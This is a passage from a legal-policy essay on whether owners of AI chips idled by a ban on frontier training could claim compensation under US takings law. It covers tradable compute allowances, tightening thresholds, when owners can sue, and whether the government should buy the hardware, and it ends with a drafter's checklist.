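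Congress would also have to fund any claims office it created, or owners would spend a year or two on paperwork and then sue anyway. The statute should still let anyone who rejects the arbitrator's figure sue in the Court of Federal Claims.

### Would tradable allowances count as value or as payment?

Congress could also permit a fixed national total of medium-sized training each year and divide it among the owners of idled compute. A lab that didn't want its share could sell it to a company that needed to train a medical model. Local governments have long done this with land by giving an owner who may not build on one site transferable development rights, which allow extra building on another.

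The legal dispute is whether such rights reduce the owner's loss or pay for it. Both views go back to *Penn Central*, where Justice Brennan wrote that the railroad's transferable rights eased its burden but might not have been just compensation if the city had taken its property.

Bernadine Suitum's case raised the question more sharply because she had only one lot, which she and her husband had bought near Lake Tahoe in 1972. When she applied to build a house 17 years later, the planning agency refused because it found that the lot carried runoff into the lake's watershed. She was entitled to rights that she could sell to people with buildable land. The agency's appraiser thought the lot without its rights would sell for $7,125 to $16,750. He valued one of those rights at $30,000 to $35,000 if she sold it with an allocation, the separate permission to start building in a given year. A former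 agency employee swore that the rights had little or no value.

In *Suitum v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (1997), Suitum's lawyer argued to the U.S. Supreme Court that a chance to sell transferable development rights was not a remaining use of her land. Justice Souter's opinion for the Court decided only that she could bring her claim and left open how to count the rights. Justice Scalia, joined by Justices O'Connor and Thomas, would have counted them only as compensation for a taking, like cash or a coupon from the government, and not as evidence that no taking had occurred. Otherwise, he warned, governments could escape the total-taking rule by giving every owner some rights worth much less than the land. He thought *Penn Central* was different because the railroad owned at least eight nearby parcels that could benefit from its rights.

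Scalia's view has since gained support. Chief Justice Roberts cited it in *Horne*, though that case concerned physical appropriation. In February 2025 a Florida appeals court adopted it in ruling for the Shands family, whom the City of Marathon had offered transferable rights. The court held that these rights could not defeat a total-taking claim by an owner with no economic use left. The city's *Appendix* (2026) reprints the opinion and a later dissent by Chief Judge Logue, who wrote that every other court to consider the question had ruled the other way. On June 8, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the city's appeal, according to Law360's *City of Marathon, Florida, Petitioner v. Rodney Shands, et al* (2026). *Inverse Condemnation* (2026), whose author's side represents the family, acknowledges that the refusal doesn't endorse the ruling. The case now returns to the trial court to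 determine the payment.

The choice could be worth billions of dollars to an AI firm. Suppose that chips worth $6.0 billion fall to $1.2 billion in a glut, and that the owner receives compute allowances worth $1.5 billion. The loss is then:

Allowances as value left: (6.0 − 1.2 − 1.5) ÷ 6.0 = 55%

Allowances as payment: (6.0 − 1.2) ÷ 6.0 = 80%

The owner would probably receive nothing more if its loss were 55%, but if the loss were 80%, it would have a serious claim to $4.8 billion, less the $1.5 billion it had already received.

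Neither the Florida decision nor Scalia's opinion binds the Federal Circuit. For a partial loss, that court would probably count allowances as remaining value, since Judge Dyk held in *Cienega Gardens* that benefits built into a legal scheme count in deciding whether a taking occurred. For a total loss, Scalia's argument is better, because giving the owner an allowance doesn't give the asset a lawful use.

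A drafter can strengthen the government's position by letting owners use the allowances on their own chips, because the allowances would then preserve a use of the restricted property itself, which Suitum's rights did not. A firm that could use its allowances only at another of its clusters would resemble Penn Central, which owned nearby parcels, while a firm that had to shut down its only cluster would resemble Suitum.

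Trading also poses a safety risk, since one buyer could collect enough allowances for a very large run, so the limit on each run would have to apply however many allowances a firm held. The scheme could also fail commercially if the regulator issued too many allowances. Souter observed that thin trading might lead to low valuations of Suitum's rights, and he put that risk on the agency that had invented the scheme.

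### How lawful uses disappear

The value a ban leaves on the day it takes effect may not last. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. A regulator that wanted to hold capability steady would have to lower its limits at the same rate. The prohibited level in the MIRI draft would fall from 10^24 operations to 10^22 in a little over four years. Within two years, a lab would need approval to repeat the training of AlphaFold 2, and within six it would need a special exemption. The largest group of chips an owner could keep unmonitored would shrink from 16 H100s to fewer than two in the first two years.

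MIRI's ban on research into better algorithms should slow this trend, but a single invention can also bring faster progress than the trend predicts. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

Gradual tightening makes the loss harder to measure. If a regulator lowered the limits four times and each step removed a quarter of the chips' remaining value, no single 25% loss would support a claim, but together the steps would remove 68% of the original value. The owner would ask the court to treat the four steps as one restriction. The government would argue that each was a separate rule and that the statute had warned everyone to expect the tightening.

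Publishing a schedule of future limits in the statute would let owners and courts value the chips at the start. But it would leave the public exposed if algorithms improved faster than the schedule allowed for, so the regulator would also need an emergency power. The MIRI draft lets the coalition's director-general change a threshold immediately, but only for 30 days unless the United States and China agree to continue. A short time limit like this makes an expensive mistake less likely.

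If a ban defines capability broadly, a lawful use can become illegal without any change in the law. Users often get more out of a finished model by giving it tools or more time to work, so a model with no banned capability when the law is enacted might display one a year later. The owner would then hold an illegal asset without having altered the model.

Limits on running models are easier to overlook because they sound technical. To help inspectors tell inference from training, the MIRI draft would allow limits on the links between chips, the speed of their arithmetic and memory, and the precision of their calculations. Slower links between servers mostly hurt training, but halving the speed of a chip's memory might halve the income of a business that runs models for customers. A statute could require the regulator to choose the limit that does the least harm to permitted work.

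The draft's strictest rule would require owners to switch off their chips if the available methods could not verify what the chips were doing. A drafter who includes such a rule should assume that it could turn a partial loss into a total one, and should provide for payment to the owners.

### When the owner can sue

Licenses and exemptions also affect when a claim is ripe, or ready for a court to decide. The Supreme Court held in 1985 that requiring a permit is not itself a taking, because the agency may grant it. An owner therefore usually has to apply and get a final decision on what the owner may do. In *Suitum*, Souter explained that planning agencies have wide discretion to soften their own rules, so nobody can know how far a rule goes until the agency has decided how to apply it.

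Suitum had reached that point because the agency had made a final decision on how to classify her lot and had no discretion left to let her build. The agency argued that she should first try to sell her development rights, but the Court said that a judge could estimate their value from expert evidence, as judges do with other property. The agency's power to block a particular buyer didn't matter, since there were plenty of other lawful buyers.

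Souter also rejected the idea that an agency could delay a claim year after year until the owner won a permit lottery. A court should instead discount the permit's value to reflect the chance of getting it. If a charter to build advanced AI would be worth $2 billion and the firm had a 30% chance of getting one, the charter would add $600 million to the value left after the ban.

A firm that faces a fixed limit on training operations could probably sue as soon as the ban passed, because the Federal Circuit did not make Maritrans wait for its barges' retirement dates. A firm that needed a license would normally have to wait for a refusal. It could argue that an extraordinary delay amounted to a refusal, but courts allow agencies a lot of time. In *Bass Enterprises v. United States* (2004), the Federal Circuit found no taking after a 45-month delay in deciding whether a company could drill for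 oil and gas near a nuclear waste site. A delay that long would use up most of the working life of many chips.

An exemption postpones a claim only if it could reduce the loss. If officials may allow inference on a banned model, a court would probably expect the owner to request permission first. In June, Tedford's Tenancy asked the Supreme Court whether an owner must also request relief that can't help. A drafter who adds a meaningless exemption to delay lawsuits may gain little time and make the government look unfair.

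Owners can also lose a claim by waiting too long, because claims in the Court of Federal Claims expire after six years. Lawyers may disagree about whether that period began with the ban, a later lowering of the threshold or the refusal of a license. The statute could pause the period while a license application is pending, which would remove the incentive to sue early as a precaution.

Owners who sue early are likely to plead more than one theory. The National Law Review describes *RCM Hill LLC v. Hill County*, in which the plaintiff says that the county's data center moratorium made its property worthless. The plaintiff claims an automatic taking, pleads an alternative in case that claim fails, and argues that the county had no authority to impose the moratorium.

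### Keeping the chips or buying them

Allowing lawful uses reduces the compensation bill because it preserves the machines, but a government or company could return them to forbidden training. Arms-control experts call the time this would take the breakout time. Scher and colleagues estimate that a breakout might take a country a decade or more if the world scrapped its AI chips and the factories that make them, but very little time if the chips remained. They accept this risk to keep existing models in use, because they expect strong monitoring and enforcement to deter a breakout.

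The government could instead buy the hardware and retire it. This would best protect against a quick return to training, and paying the owners would settle the takings question. But it would give up the value of running existing models, and it would work only if other countries did the same.

Buying the chips costs the government more at first than leaving them in private hands, but the final difference depends on what happens to prices. If chips worth $6.0 billion lost 40% of their value, the government would probably owe nothing for leaving them with their owner, so buying them would cost about $6.0 billion more. If a glut reduced their value by 80% and the owner won its case, the government would owe $4.8 billion and the owner would keep the chips, so buying them would cost $1.2 billion more. If the government banned training first and bought the chips afterwards at a lower price, the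 owner could argue that the ban was part of the plan to acquire them and that the price should ignore its effect.

Congress could also buy and remove only the fast network that joins a cluster's servers, which large-scale training needs and most inference does not. This would cost far less than buying the chips, but it would delay an owner determined to break the law for less time than scrapping the chips would. The owner could replace the network much sooner than the chips, and researchers may find ways to train over slower links.

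The choice depends mainly on whether inference is safe. If existing models are harmless to run, owners can keep most of the benefits of their chips under monitoring, and the government will owe them relatively little. But if running the models can help to build superintelligence, inspectors must also judge what each model is working on. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable of helping that much. That judgment is harder to defend now that AI seems to be speeding up AI research. If governments had to stop inference too, owners would lose their best remaining use, their claims would be strongest, and buying the hardware would look much less extravagant.

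### A drafter's checklist

- List the lawful uses in the statute, and say whether they prevail over general definitions of dangerous AI.
- Test each use on a firm with one ordinary cluster. Could it do the work, and would anyone pay?
- End frontier training at once, but allow time for moving chips and changing networks.
- Give every license a deadline, and say what happens if officials miss it.
- Let owners sell or lease chips to any buyer with a lawful use, and track the transfers.
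- Let owners use compute allowances on their own chips, and budget for the possibility that a court will count the allowances only as payment.
- Publish planned reductions in the thresholds, and put a time limit on emergency changes.
- Fund a claims office, starting with models that developers must delete, and stop the six-year clock while applications are pending.
- Decide before enactment which chips the government will buy if monitoring fails.
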